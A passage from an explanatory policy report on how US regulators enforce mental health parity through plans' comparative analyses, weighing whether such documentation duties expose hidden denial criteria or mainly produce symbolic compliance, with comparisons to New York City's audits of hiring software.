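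The three departments described a comparative analysis as a possible starting point for cases about networks and said that reviewing one "is not a substitute for investigative work". In the year to July 2023, EBSA had more than 25 such investigations open and issued two initial determinations. The duty to document may have helped investigators decide where to look, but they found out what the companies were doing through subpoenas, interviews and claims data, which EBSA could already use before 2021.

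### Comparing the account with the claims

A plan's explanation can help an investigator even when it is wrong, as long as it is specific enough to check. One insurer told EBSA that it set payment rates for medical and mental health clinicians in a similar way, using a formula tied to Medicare's rates. In a sample of paid claims, EBSA found that the insurer had paid medical claims at 120 to 123 percent of Medicare's rates and mental health claims at 88 to 98 percent. The insurer could not explain how its formula had produced the difference.

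Something other than the stated formula, or some undisclosed part of it, must have set those rates. EBSA could establish that a hidden criterion existed, without learning what it was, only because the insurer had described a method that implied roughly equal results. If the insurer had written that it paid "market rates", the same claims data would still have looked suspicious but would not have contradicted its account.

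CMS had a smaller success of this type. The insurer that had required mental health patients to show progress told the agency that it had dropped the rule. When CMS later learned that the insurer's website still referred to the old criteria, it held the insurer to that statement and ordered it to remove the references.

More often, plans changed their accounts. When EBSA asked about the factors in an earlier answer, plans frequently named new ones, and the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury wrote that it was often unclear which set, "if any", reflected what the plan had really considered. Such a contradiction shows that the account is unreliable and gives the investigator a reason to continue, but it does not identify the real criterion. Such changes also weaken the idea that a written account binds the company, since a company that can revise its reasons several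 times without penalty has committed to little.

Supporters therefore want a named person to sign the documentation. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, the 2024 rule required a list of participants and also certification by a named fiduciary, a person with a legal duty to run the plan in its members' interest. The certification would have applied to plan years from January 2025, but it is part of the rule that the current administration has declined to enforce. Regulators have therefore had little chance to learn whether personal responsibility makes the documentation more accurate.

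### The drug-testing case

The parity case with the best-documented costs and results began in January 2020, more than a year before the documentation duty took effect. EBSA opened an investigation of a single self-funded plan, which paid claims from its own money rather than buying insurance. The company that processed the plan's claims was automatically denying payment for drug tests when the claim carried an addiction diagnosis, but not when it carried other diagnoses.

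The company fixed the problem for that plan. EBSA suspected that the company was denying the same claims for its 30 other self-funded clients, which covered more than 170,000 people, but the company refused to fix the problem for them. It argued that the plans controlled the terms of coverage and were responsible for their own compliance. EBSA investigated the company's operations and confirmed that all 30 plans had the same problem. EBSA had no power to cite the company, so it requested comparative analyses from all 30 plans and discussed corrections with them to get them to pressure the company. Most of the plans had not known about the denials.

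The company gave in. The case took 33 months from opening to full correction and more than 2,100 hours of work by over 20 investigators, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported. That is about 70 hours for each of the 30 plans. Between November 2021 and July 2022, the company reprocessed more than 3,000 denied claims worth nearly $2 million, which led to payments of more than $1 million, according to the Department of Labor. It also adopted new procedures with all 31 plans so they would pay for drug tests according to their terms.

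The automated denial system did have a hidden criterion, a fixed rule that compared a procedure with a diagnosis. Most of the plans legally responsible for the rule did not know it existed. But EBSA had found the rule and confirmed its use before it asked the 30 plans for their analyses, so the requests did not expose it. They gave the agency leverage over a company that it could not cite directly.

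The case also counts against the claim that a duty to document makes plans examine their own rules. The duty was already in force when EBSA requested the 30 analyses, yet most of the plans did not know how their processor handled these claims. A supporter could reasonably answer that the idea is sound and the plans did not know because few had done the required analysis by then. But a plan that did the analysis using only its own documents would also have missed the rule. It would have had to ask the processor how the software treated each diagnosis, or test a sample of denied claims.

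### Limits that plans dropped when asked

EBSA often got outright exclusions removed with much less effort. A plan covering more than 2,500 people paid for other autism care but excluded applied behavior analysis, a common therapy. EBSA's Dallas office asked about the exclusion while preparing to request an analysis, and the plan removed it before the request went out. Another plan, with more than 16,000 members, did not cover the same therapy after age 18. It dropped the age limit after questions from the Cincinnati office and paid more than $60,000 in past claims. A large national administrator took steps to remove a similar exclusion, which had potentially affected more than 190,000 people in over 50 plans, before EBSA had requested any analyses from its clients.

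The three departments wrote that when plans were asked for basic information about such exclusions, they would often "remove, rather than justify" them. More than half of the plans and insurers that had agreed to changes by July 2022 did so without an initial determination. A year later, the departments reported that most corrections still came without a determination, and that plans were increasingly willing to act early to avoid one. According to McDermott Will & Schulte, EBSA gave similar reasons for making few final determinations up to July 2025.

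These numbers are good evidence that documentation requirements pressure plans to remove exclusions, but poor evidence that the requirements expose hidden criteria. Patients could already read most of the exclusions in their plan documents, and a plan that removed one no longer had to explain it. An early removal also does not prove that a limit was unlawful, because a plan has a reason to drop a limit it could have defended if the analysis would cost more than the limit saves.

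Regulatory pressure sometimes changes prior authorization requirements too. One plan with more than 3,000 members based its requirement on factors including "elasticity of demand" (how much more care people use when it costs them less) and "high outlier cost". It did not adequately define the thresholds, even after an insufficiency letter, and EBSA issued an initial determination. The plan and its administrator then stopped requiring prior authorization for electroconvulsive therapy, magnetic brain stimulation and psychological testing. The change applied to 135 plans covering more than 770,000 people. It is one of the largest reported corrections to prior authorization, but the departments' account of it does not include the cost threshold for a "high outlier".

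The plan that gave up two successive limits on autism therapy is a harder case for supporters. When EBSA's Los Angeles office objected to the original exclusion, it told the plan to supply a comparative analysis if it wanted to keep any limit on the therapy. The plan's written correction mentioned no limit, so the new review requirement was a hidden criterion, and EBSA found it only by checking on claims. Without that check, the problem would have looked corrected on paper while families waited for payment.

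### What Allstate's filing contained

None of these parity cases exposed a savings target behind a threshold or a variable that a model had learned from past data. Car insurance provides a closer example. Allstate, a large US insurer, asked Maryland regulators to approve a new method of setting prices for its existing customers. Allstate said its "retention model" was meant to limit cancellations by customers shocked by a sudden price increase. The Markup (2020), a technology news organization, reported that after regulators asked questions, Allstate submitted thousands of pages of documentation, including data on how the change would affect each customer. The regulators rejected the filing.

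Years later, The Markup and Consumer Reports (2020) investigated the model together. The filing was in a state database, so they needed no leak or lawsuit. The Markup downloaded the tables as PDF files, converted them into data and published its code so that others could repeat the analysis. Its methods article (2020) dates the filing to 2013, but The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) gives 2014.

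The reporters used statistical regressions to find which customers would pay more. One of them told Marketplace (2020), a business news program, that customers with expensive policies faced increases of up to 20 percent, while the model capped increases for people with cheaper policies at about 5 percent. The method would also have severely limited discounts for customers who already paid a lot. The reporters called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders.

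The filing gave the current and proposed price for individual customers, which no narrative description of the model would have done. With both prices, an outsider could look for the pattern without understanding the model or trusting the company's description of it. Allstate may even have been truthful about its goal. One way to limit cancellations is to save the largest increases for customers who are unlikely to leave, and a reader could not learn whether the model did that from a sentence about avoiding "sticker shock". The data exposed the pattern of prices, but the motive has to be inferred.

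For a health plan, the equivalent would be a file with a row for every request for care, listing the diagnosis, the service, whether the software flagged the request, and what the plan decided. An analyst could use it to look for a rule like the one in the drug-testing case, or for signs that a model was treating patients from some districts differently. Under federal guidance, plans should be ready to supply samples of covered and denied claims, but the five items in the statute do not include a complete file. Medical records are far more sensitive than car insurance prices, so a regulator could not simply post such a file in a public database.

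The Markup found this level of detail rare even in car insurance, because insurers typically keep it from public view. Maryland's regulators obtained it by asking further questions about a method that still needed their approval, and they could reject it if the answers did not satisfy them. EBSA usually asks about a limit already in force, and the plan can keep denying claims under that limit while the agency reads the analysis.

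## The case that documentation mainly produces paperwork

Allstate had to give Maryland's regulators prices for individual customers before it could use its new method. Health plans, by contrast, usually give regulators a narrative they wrote or paid someone to write about a limit already in force. Skeptics of documentation duties expect plans to improve the narrative without changing the limit.

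Skeptics argue that a company decides what goes into the account of its own conduct, and the law does not specify exactly how much it must include. A regulator can quickly check whether a document defines its factors and names its authors, but needs claims data and interviews to learn how staff or software treat patients, as EBSA did in the drug-testing case. A company that wants to stay out of trouble will therefore put its effort into the document, which costs less to change than its claims operation and is what regulators will probably look at.

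The result would be symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the formal measures a law requires without changing the practice the law targets. This can happen without anyone lying, because someone who writes the documentation only from the company's manuals may sincerely believe it is accurate.

### From equal-opportunity offices to impact assessments

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea by studying US employment law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, according to *110*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations about Edelman's research. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and created grievance procedures. In a 1992 article, Edelman used a survey of 346 organizations to trace when they adopted such offices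 and rules. Those with closer ties to government tended to adopt them sooner.

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) extended the argument to judges. Once grievance procedures were common, employers' lawyers cited them as proof of good faith, and courts increasingly accepted the procedures without asking whether they worked. Part of the evidence came from Edelman and colleagues' 2011 study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what the law means. The court study is good evidence that judges deferred to procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures were ineffective. The 1992 survey recorded whether employers created an office, not whether they discriminated less afterwards.

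In a review of the book, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec lists three conditions that Edelman thought encouraged symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants. Parity law has all three, because it doesn't define "comparable" numerically, the statute sets no target for denials or waiting times, and many plans pay outsiders to write their analyses.

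The accounting scholar Michael Power reached a similar view by studying auditors. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how Britain extended auditing from company finances to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could seldom judge surgery or teaching directly, so they checked whether an organization had a system for monitoring its own quality. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" and thought they could fail in two ways. An organization might keep the audit separate from its real work, so that nothing changed, or it might rearrange the work around whatever auditors could check. He drew on the history of auditing and examples from public services, but did not measure how often either failure occurred.

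Documentation requirements could make health insurance limits stricter. A cutoff of 20 therapy sessions is easier to document than a psychiatrist's judgment about whether a patient needs more, so a plan worried about its paperwork might replace the judgment with the cutoff.

The law professor Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021). He interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers, and described companies that could produce policies, training records and privacy impact assessments even though their product engineers gave privacy little thought. Interviews can help explain how this happens inside a company, but they cannot establish how common it is.

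Andrew Selbst, another law professor, studied algorithmic impact assessments, which are closer to a comparative analysis of an automated denial system. In these assessments, a developer describes the harm its software might do and the steps it has taken to prevent it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst expected fear of liability and the profit motive to weaken companies' efforts to prevent harm. But Selbst thought the documents could teach policymakers something even if companies only partly complied. Since there was little experience with mandatory assessments of algorithms, Selbst relied on research about environmental impact statements and how technology companies work.

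Parity regulators have learned from bad documents in the way Selbst expected. Their reports to Congress list which terms plans leave undefined and which comparisons plans skip, so whoever drafts the next rules knows fairly exactly which gaps to close.

### EBSA's suspicion

By the second year of the parity duty, EBSA suspected something like symbolic compliance. The Department of Labor wrote in 2023 that EBSA was "increasingly concerned" that some plans and insurers were focusing more on "the task of documenting a parity analysis and avoiding obvious red flags" than on achieving parity. Some supplied the minimum needed to avoid an insufficiency finding and left out information that EBSA needed to decide whether their limits were lawful. Investigators then had to spend time obtaining it, including information on how plans applied the limits in practice.

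This passage closely matches the skeptics' argument, but it is weak evidence. The department did not say how many plans behaved this way or give an example. It also asked Congress for more money and new powers in the same part of the report, so it had a reason to emphasize how much work uncooperative plans created.

The concern is also hard to reconcile with the quality of the analyses. A company skilled at symbolic compliance should be able to meet the formal requirements, yet no first submission in that period was sufficient, and most lacked several elements that the statute requires. One explanation is that plans didn't need a polished document. EBSA had held off on early findings of non-compliance because the process was new, so a plan could send a thin draft and then supply only what EBSA demanded in each letter. An outside observer, though, would have trouble distinguishing this strategy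 from an honest employer's confusion.

EBSA has the staffing problem that skeptics describe. In 2022 it had about one investigator for every 7,700 health plans, and it was devoting nearly a quarter of its enforcement program to limits of this kind. Even so, its investigators looked beyond form. They wrote each insufficiency letter for the particular plan, included follow-up questions about the limit, and often asked for data on real claims. In Edelman's account, judges eventually accepted the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment, whereas parity regulators rejected nearly every analysis they first received.

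### Analyses written by outsiders

According to Crowell & Moring, EBSA used the fourth report to Congress to caution plans against relying on consultants who do not know a plan's operations to complete its comparative analyses. McDermott Will & Schulte similarly advised employers to make sure that anyone who drafts an analysis knows how the plan designs and applies its limits. Crowell & Moring ends its summary by offering to help plans develop "robust" analyses, a small example of the market for compliance work that Edelman described.

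A consultant working from plan documents can supply definitions and a well-organized comparison, but can't learn from those documents what the claims system actually does. BenefitsPRO (2026) described an enforcement case in which an administrator had updated its claims software for medical benefits but not for mental health benefits. Someone reading only the written rules could easily have missed the difference. If the claims system used a trained model, the consultant would find it even harder to identify the real criterion.

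EBSA found that plans that split medical and mental health benefits between two companies "rarely obtained a complete comparative analysis from either service provider". Some self-insured employers were surprised to learn that they, not the companies they had hired, were responsible for complying with parity law.

For employers, these findings fit inexperience better than strategy, since an employer that didn't know it had the duty can hardly have been faking compliance. Administrators are harder to excuse because they work with these limits every day and know how their own systems operate. A small employer can reasonably hire a consultant, since it has no parity specialist on staff and a consultant who questions the administrator may produce a better analysis than the employer could. EBSA's warning concerns consultants who don't question the administrator, and the law firms' summaries give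 no figures on how many there are.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

A New York City law provides a test of the skeptics' argument outside health care. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate (0.4) divided by the men's (0.5), or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

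For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these audit reports and notices in the fall of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

These figures are not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a person's judgment. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published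 audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Their sample also consisted largely of employers that had hired graduates of one university, so it may not represent the city's employers.

The audits that employers published looked favorable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues point out that withholding an audit could be a rational choice. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, whereas a published audit with bad numbers could help someone bring a much costlier discrimination case.

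The comparative analysis requirement also gives a plan a reason not to compare its denial rates, because the plan must report any finding that it is not in compliance. But a plan cannot avoid the requirement as easily as a New York employer can, because parity law covers a treatment limitation whether a nurse or a computer program applies it, and regulators can demand the analysis.

Even an audit that follows the New York law can reveal very little. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024. The law lets auditors use test data when there is not enough real data, and some of these audits used randomly generated applicant scores. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

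Missing information was more common, with the race or sex of some applicants unknown in 83 percent of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Suppose the tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group. If all of the others belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the example of 100 men and 100 women, adding 50 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's selection rate anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

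On that extreme assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. Both figures show that a reassuring ratio can be weak evidence that a tool doesn't discriminate, though neither is an estimate of how many tools do.

Vague rules explain some of these weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But the impact ratio has an exact formula. It divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1, yet 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. More precise rules would not have fixed that unless someone also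 checked the results.

The New York City agency responsible for enforcing the AI hiring law did little checking. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 through June 2025 and found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also depended on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the agency.

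The comptroller's findings support the skeptics' conclusion more than their reasoning. Skeptics expect regulators to concentrate on form because it is easy to check, but this agency missed many possible problems that others found by reading the same pages. A more active regulator might have obtained better audits under the same law. After the comptroller's audit, DLA Piper recommended a "privileged review" of employers' existing bias audits, which generally allows the lawyers' findings to stay confidential.

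A separate law requires an annual report on the algorithmic tools that New York City agencies use. In 2026 the state comptroller questioned the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson responded that the March report had documented a record number of tools, according to City & State (2026). A longer list is some progress, but it doesn't show which tools agencies left out.

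### Poor drafts and useful leads

The simplest reply to the skeptics is that plans are still learning. Plans that received a regulator's comments often improved, and EBSA noted in the fourth report that further questions and answers had cured many deficiencies, according to McDermott Will & Schulte. EBSA saw no marked improvement in first submissions in the second year, and CMS saw no significant improvement in 2024 and 2025. But EBSA has requested analyses from so few plans that many of the first submissions in each round must have come from plans that had never received such comments.

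A skeptic could respond that these plans learned only to answer EBSA's questions. Large administrators would be a better test of the learning explanation, because they serve many plans and have seen many insufficiency letters. If inexperience were the main problem, their analyses should have improved faster than those of employers receiving a first request, but the published counts do not separate the two groups.

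Even a company's poor account of its own practices can help an investigator, as when an insurer described a payment formula that its claims data contradicted. Similarly, Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data in the New York audits only because the law requires employers to disclose how many applicants have no recorded race or sex. Bad results are also harder to obscure in a required statistic than in a required explanation. Some employers may have hidden theirs, but many published at least one unfavorable number. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

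A duty to document sometimes changes practice before anyone reads the document. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. The employer changed its practice without revealing how the tools worked, much as an insurance plan might drop an exclusion to avoid defending it.

Structures that begin as symbols can also come to have practical effects. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 US private employers over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Employers that made particular staff or committees responsible for diversity later had more women and Black people in management, while diversity training had little effect. If this pattern holds for health plans, an analysis should do more good when a particular person has to answer for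 it. The fiduciary certification in the 2024 rule would have tested this, but the rule is not being enforced.

Enforcement can also become more substantive. DLA Piper reports that after the comptroller's audit, the New York agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would let the agency see a tool at work, which reading a bias audit would not.

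### Telling symbolic compliance from inexperience

To distinguish inexperience from symbolic compliance, a regulator would have to follow the same plans through several rounds and compare each new analysis with what happened to claims. Consider again the plan in the Department of Labor's guide that denies psychiatric hospital stays far more often than medical ones. Suppose a regulator objects that the plan has not defined its factors, and the next analysis defines them all. If the plan had simply been inexperienced, defining the factors should lead it to examine the difference in denials, then either reduce it or explain it in a way the claims files support. Under symbolic compliance, the definitions would improve but the unexplained difference would remain.

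The facts a plan omits can also help distinguish symbolic compliance from inexperience. An inexperienced author should omit helpful facts about as often as damaging ones, so inexperience is a poor explanation if plans regularly report only the figures that favor them. EBSA complained that many plans discussed similarities in access but did not explain apparent differences. This is only weak evidence of symbolic compliance, because a novice might also think the task was to argue the plan's case.

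Neither observation would be conclusive from one plan. Denial rates can fall because clinicians stop requesting a treatment they expect the plan to refuse, or because an insurer changes its software for unrelated reasons. A regulator would need to compare plans that had to produce an analysis with similar plans that did not, on requests and waiting times as well as denials. The published counts of letters and determinations can't replace that comparison, because they combine different plans in each period and do not track patients' access to care.

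Mental health organizations want plans to collect much of this evidence routinely. In December 2025 the American Psychiatric Association (2025) and 14 other groups urged the three federal departments to keep moving from "paper attestations to proof of compliance". Their suggested measures include denial rates, use of out-of-network care, payment rates against standard benchmarks, and waiting times, which callers posing as patients can help measure. They would keep the comparative analysis, but plans would use it to explain their data.

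The groups pointed to Georgia, where the insurance commissioner announced more than $20 million in fines against 22 insurers after audits identified over 6,000 parity violations. The groups did not say how many violations affected patients' claims and how many concerned paperwork. Some of the groups represent clinicians and treatment providers, who would benefit if plans paid for more care, although that does not make the proposed measures less useful.

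Daniel Aronowitz, the head of EBSA, shares some of their dissatisfaction. BenefitsPRO reported that he thinks the comparison requirements have worked poorly and would rather focus on whether patients can get care. That could mean collecting the data the groups want, or asking plans for fewer comparisons.

Outcome data alone would not identify a hidden criterion, since a higher denial rate might come from a learned proxy, a stricter reviewer or a real difference in the cases. The American Psychiatric Association and its co-signers wrote that plans already collect much of this information, but also reported that many employers cannot get quantitative data from the administrators they hire. These employers can pay for a comparative analysis and have no way to check its accuracy.

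## The plans' case that the duty is unclear and misdirected

An employer that can't get denial rates from its administrator must still explain in writing how that administrator decides claims. Employers and insurers see this as one of several faults in the duty. Bettelheim reports that employers generally support the idea of parity but find the compliance standards too subjective and too technical. If they are right, a failed analysis may be evidence of a badly written law rather than a hidden criterion.

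Much of this case comes from three associations. The ERISA Industry Committee (ERIC) and the Business Group on Health represent large employers, and the Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness represents companies that manage mental health coverage. ERISA is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the 1974 law that governs private employers' benefit plans. The associations' members would save money under a lighter duty, so their complaints need checking against what regulators found.

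### A standard that plans fail at first

The failure rate is the plans' best evidence that the duty is unclear. In July 2025, more than four years after the duty began, CMS was still finding every first submission insufficient. The companies that have fallen short include Humana and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas, large insurers that can afford specialist lawyers, so lack of skill is not a very convincing explanation.

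Some plans, though, supplied what was missing once a regulator explained it, which suggests that the standard was possible to meet. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas eventually provided the definitions CMS wanted, and EBSA reported that further questions and answers had resolved many deficiencies.

These cures are consistent with the complaint that the standard is unclear. If it were unclear, plans would fail at first and pass once someone told them exactly what to add, which is roughly what happened. The insufficiency letter then serves as the real guidance, but it informs only the plan that receives it and, at best, other clients of the same administrator.

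The kind of gap a regulator found is better evidence of whether a plan was confused or unprepared. A plan that wrote "high cost" without a dollar amount, or listed its factors for medical and mental health care without comparing them, left out something the federal FAQs had plainly asked for since April 2021. Unclear wording also can't explain why many plans had not started an analysis when the first requests arrived.

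The complaint is stronger when it concerns how a limit works in operation. The statute does not specify how many claims a plan should sample or how large a difference in denial rates it must explain. The Department of Labor's example of a warning sign, denial rates of 34 and 5 percent, is little help to a plan whose rates are 12 and 9 percent. That plan's analysis might satisfy one investigator and prompt a second to ask for another year of claims.

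### No model of a passing analysis

The Business Group on Health complains of "significant gaps in the guidance" and uncertainty about reasonable steps to demonstrate compliance, according to Bettelheim. Employers and insurers particularly want an example of an analysis that passes. The guide's sample definitions show how to set a threshold for a factor, but they are not a complete comparison that a regulator has accepted.

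Congress anticipated part of this problem in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act required the departments to publish examples of compliance and non-compliance with parity law. Years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General sent a survey to 198 consumer groups, providers, employers, insurers, unions and state officials. Among the 56 that replied and others the auditors met, many were still concerned about the guidance and asked for clear, detailed examples of comparative analyses and for lists of the limits that need one. The auditors chose whom to survey and fewer than a third replied, so the survey cannot show how common these concerns are.

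The American Psychiatric Association and the organizations that signed its December 2025 letter have little reason to defend insurers, but they also asked for clearer guidance and an update to the Department of Labor's guide. They disagree with insurers about how much plans should have to prove, though both sides would benefit from knowing what counts as proof.

A published model could make symbolic compliance easier, because a plan could copy the accepted wording and change the numbers. The departments could reduce that risk by building the model around an invented plan's claims data and showing how the plan chose its sample, found an unexplained difference in denials and reported it. A plan that copied the wording would still need its own data, which a regulator could check against its claims.

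The auditors recommended more guidance, and EBSA agreed in January 2025. It promised to update the guide and, with the other agencies, to give examples of the data that health plans should collect. But EBSA designed this guidance around a new federal rule, which the next administration soon stopped enforcing.

### Documents or access

In October 2026 the Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness called for a "clearer, more workable regulatory framework". Stollings (2026) argued in the association's article, *Parity and… Building a Better Behavioral Health System*, that such a framework would let plans, regulators, clinicians and patients concentrate on access to good care, implying that the present one has them concentrate on documents.

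Enforcement data lend some support to this criticism. Every plan that uses such limits must prepare analyses, but EBSA sent only 241 requests for them between February 2021 and July 2025, or about one for every 8,400 plans under its jurisdiction. One request can cover several analyses, and states and patients can also make requests, but most plans have probably prepared, or paid for, a document that no federal regulator will read. EBSA officials told the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that when the agency did request analyses, investigators sometimes needed several rounds of interviews, depositions and subpoenas just to gather basic information.

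EBSA's own officials don't consider paperwork failures very serious. Once regulators have cited a plan for five parity violations, the Cures Act requires an audit of the plan's documents for the following year. Officials pointed out that five poorly written analyses would count as five violations, though a single violation involving a plan's network of clinicians might harm patients more. Correcting a network violation might involve recruiting clinicians and helping patients find appointments, while a poorly written analysis might only need to be rewritten.

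The analyses are still useful when an investigator checks them against claims, so the plans' criticism applies best to analyses that nobody checks this way.

### What the 2024 rule added

The Biden administration tried to tie the documents to access to care. The three departments proposed a rule in August 2023, received about 9,500 comments, and finalized it in September 2024. Plans would have to collect and evaluate relevant outcome data for each limit. If the data suggested that a limit contributed to material differences in access between mental health and medical care, the plan would have to take reasonable action to address them.

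The rule also required "meaningful benefits", which roughly meant that a plan covering a mental health condition must cover a core treatment for it wherever the plan covers core medical treatments. It banned factors and evidentiary standards that discriminate against mental health care. That ban might have applied to a length-of-stay model trained on records from years when an insurer cut psychiatric stays short more readily than medical ones. The rule required a named fiduciary to certify the analysis.

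Under the rule, a plan had ten business days to submit an analysis and another ten to answer an insufficiency letter, unless the regulator granted more time. The first deadline was about the same as the 14 days EBSA already allowed. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that plans had taken 26 days on average to produce 622 analyses. Two weeks seems reasonable for a document that a plan should already have, but less so for new claims data, for which EBSA had previously allowed up to 30 extra days.

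Most of the rule applied to plan years starting in January 2025. The data requirements, the meaningful benefits standard and the ban on discriminatory factors were to apply a year later, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Announces Enforcement Relief Regarding the 2024 Mental Health Parity Final Rule* (2025).

### ERIC's lawsuit and the suspension

ERIC sued the three departments on January 17, 2025. ERIC's *Complaint* (2025) argues that the rule "fundamentally reshapes" what the law requires of health plans. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the suit challenged the meaningful benefits standard, the standard for material differences in access, the requirements for comparative analyses, the fiduciary certification and the January 2025 start date. ERIC said that the rule exceeded the departments' authority and violated due process, and that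 it gave plans too little time to comply. The final rule came out less than four months before the first start date.

The central legal dispute is whether plans must assess results. According to Healthcare Law Insights, ERIC argues that parity law did not oblige plans to assess whether a term they apply to both medical and mental health care has a disparate impact on access to mental health care. The argument is serious because the statute requires comparing the processes and factors behind a limit, and the departments wrote in 2013 that unequal results alone do not prove a violation. A defender of the rule could reply that the statute also covers limits "in operation", which a plan can hardly assess without looking at results.

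Employers also say the government could hold them liable for differences they do not control. Patients may wait longer for a psychiatrist than for a surgeon because few psychiatrists practice nearby, and many therapists do not accept insurance. But payers influence who joins their networks by how much they offer to pay. According to Bettelheim, the Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group, found that four major insurance networks paid 16 to 59 percent less for mental health and addiction care than for physical health care. Those figures alone do not establish a parity violation, but they make it hard to attribute the whole difference in access to a shortage of clinicians.

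ERIC's suit is also in tension with the complaint that regulators care more about documents than access. The employers' association sued to stop provisions of the rule that would have made plans measure access. Employers could consistently want regulators to look at access while objecting to this standard, which set no percentage at which a difference became material. But plans that object to both narrative explanations and outcome data need to propose another way for a regulator to check how they apply their limits.

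No court has decided the case. On May 15, 2025, the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury announced that they would not enforce the new parts of the rule until 18 months after a final decision (*Statement of U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2025). Even if a decision had come at the end of 2026, the suspension would have lasted until mid-2028. The departments also encouraged states to take a similar approach to insurers. They left the statutory duty in place and told plans they could keep using the 2013 rule and the 2021 FAQs.

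The suspension began more than seven months before the data requirements were due to apply. Regulators therefore never learned whether plans could produce useful outcome data under the rule, or whether that data would have revealed limits that didn't appear in written explanations.

On March 30, 2026, the departments told the court that they would pursue significant revisions to the rule instead of defending it. They promised to propose a new rule "no later than December 31, 2026", according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Plan Mental Health Parity Proposal by End of Year* (2026). The American Psychiatric Association objected in *APA Calls for Strong Mental Health Parity Protections* (2026) that the decision was a step away from "true enforcement".

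The departments do not appear to have published the new proposal by early December 2026. On November 30, the National Association for Behavioral Healthcare (NABH, 2026) posted joint comments from provider and advocacy groups on what it called the "proposed final rule". The web page gives no date for the comments, so they may concern the 2023 proposal.

### Narrower enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, EBSA's head, Daniel Aronowitz, told staff not to use enforcement to drive policy and to rely on formal rules and published guidance where possible. Senior managers would have to approve significant enforcement actions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *DOL Retirement Unit Chief Sets Enforcement Priorities* (2026). These instructions address some of the employers' complaints, because plans had to learn the standard from letters about their own mistakes. But if EBSA sends fewer letters before it publishes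 better guidance, plans will know even less about what it expects.

A second memorandum, Field Assistance Bulletin 2026-03, followed on September 8. *Mental health parity enforcement is live* (Rosanes, 2026) describes three enforcement priorities. EBSA will look first at exclusions and other limits that apply only to mental health care, especially blanket exclusions of treatments when a plan covers similar medical treatments. It will also examine medical necessity standards and the reviews that apply them before, during or after treatment. The third priority is networks, including the terms on which clinicians join and the methods for setting their pay.

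The bulletin leaves the duty to prepare comparative analyses in place. It lets plans use proprietary clinical guidelines if they are comparable to the medical ones and no more stringent, but plans and their vendors must give the guidelines to investigators and members on request. A patient could then learn the standard a reviewer applied, but she might not learn why software sent her case to the reviewer, because a score that selects cases for review may not count as a clinical guideline.

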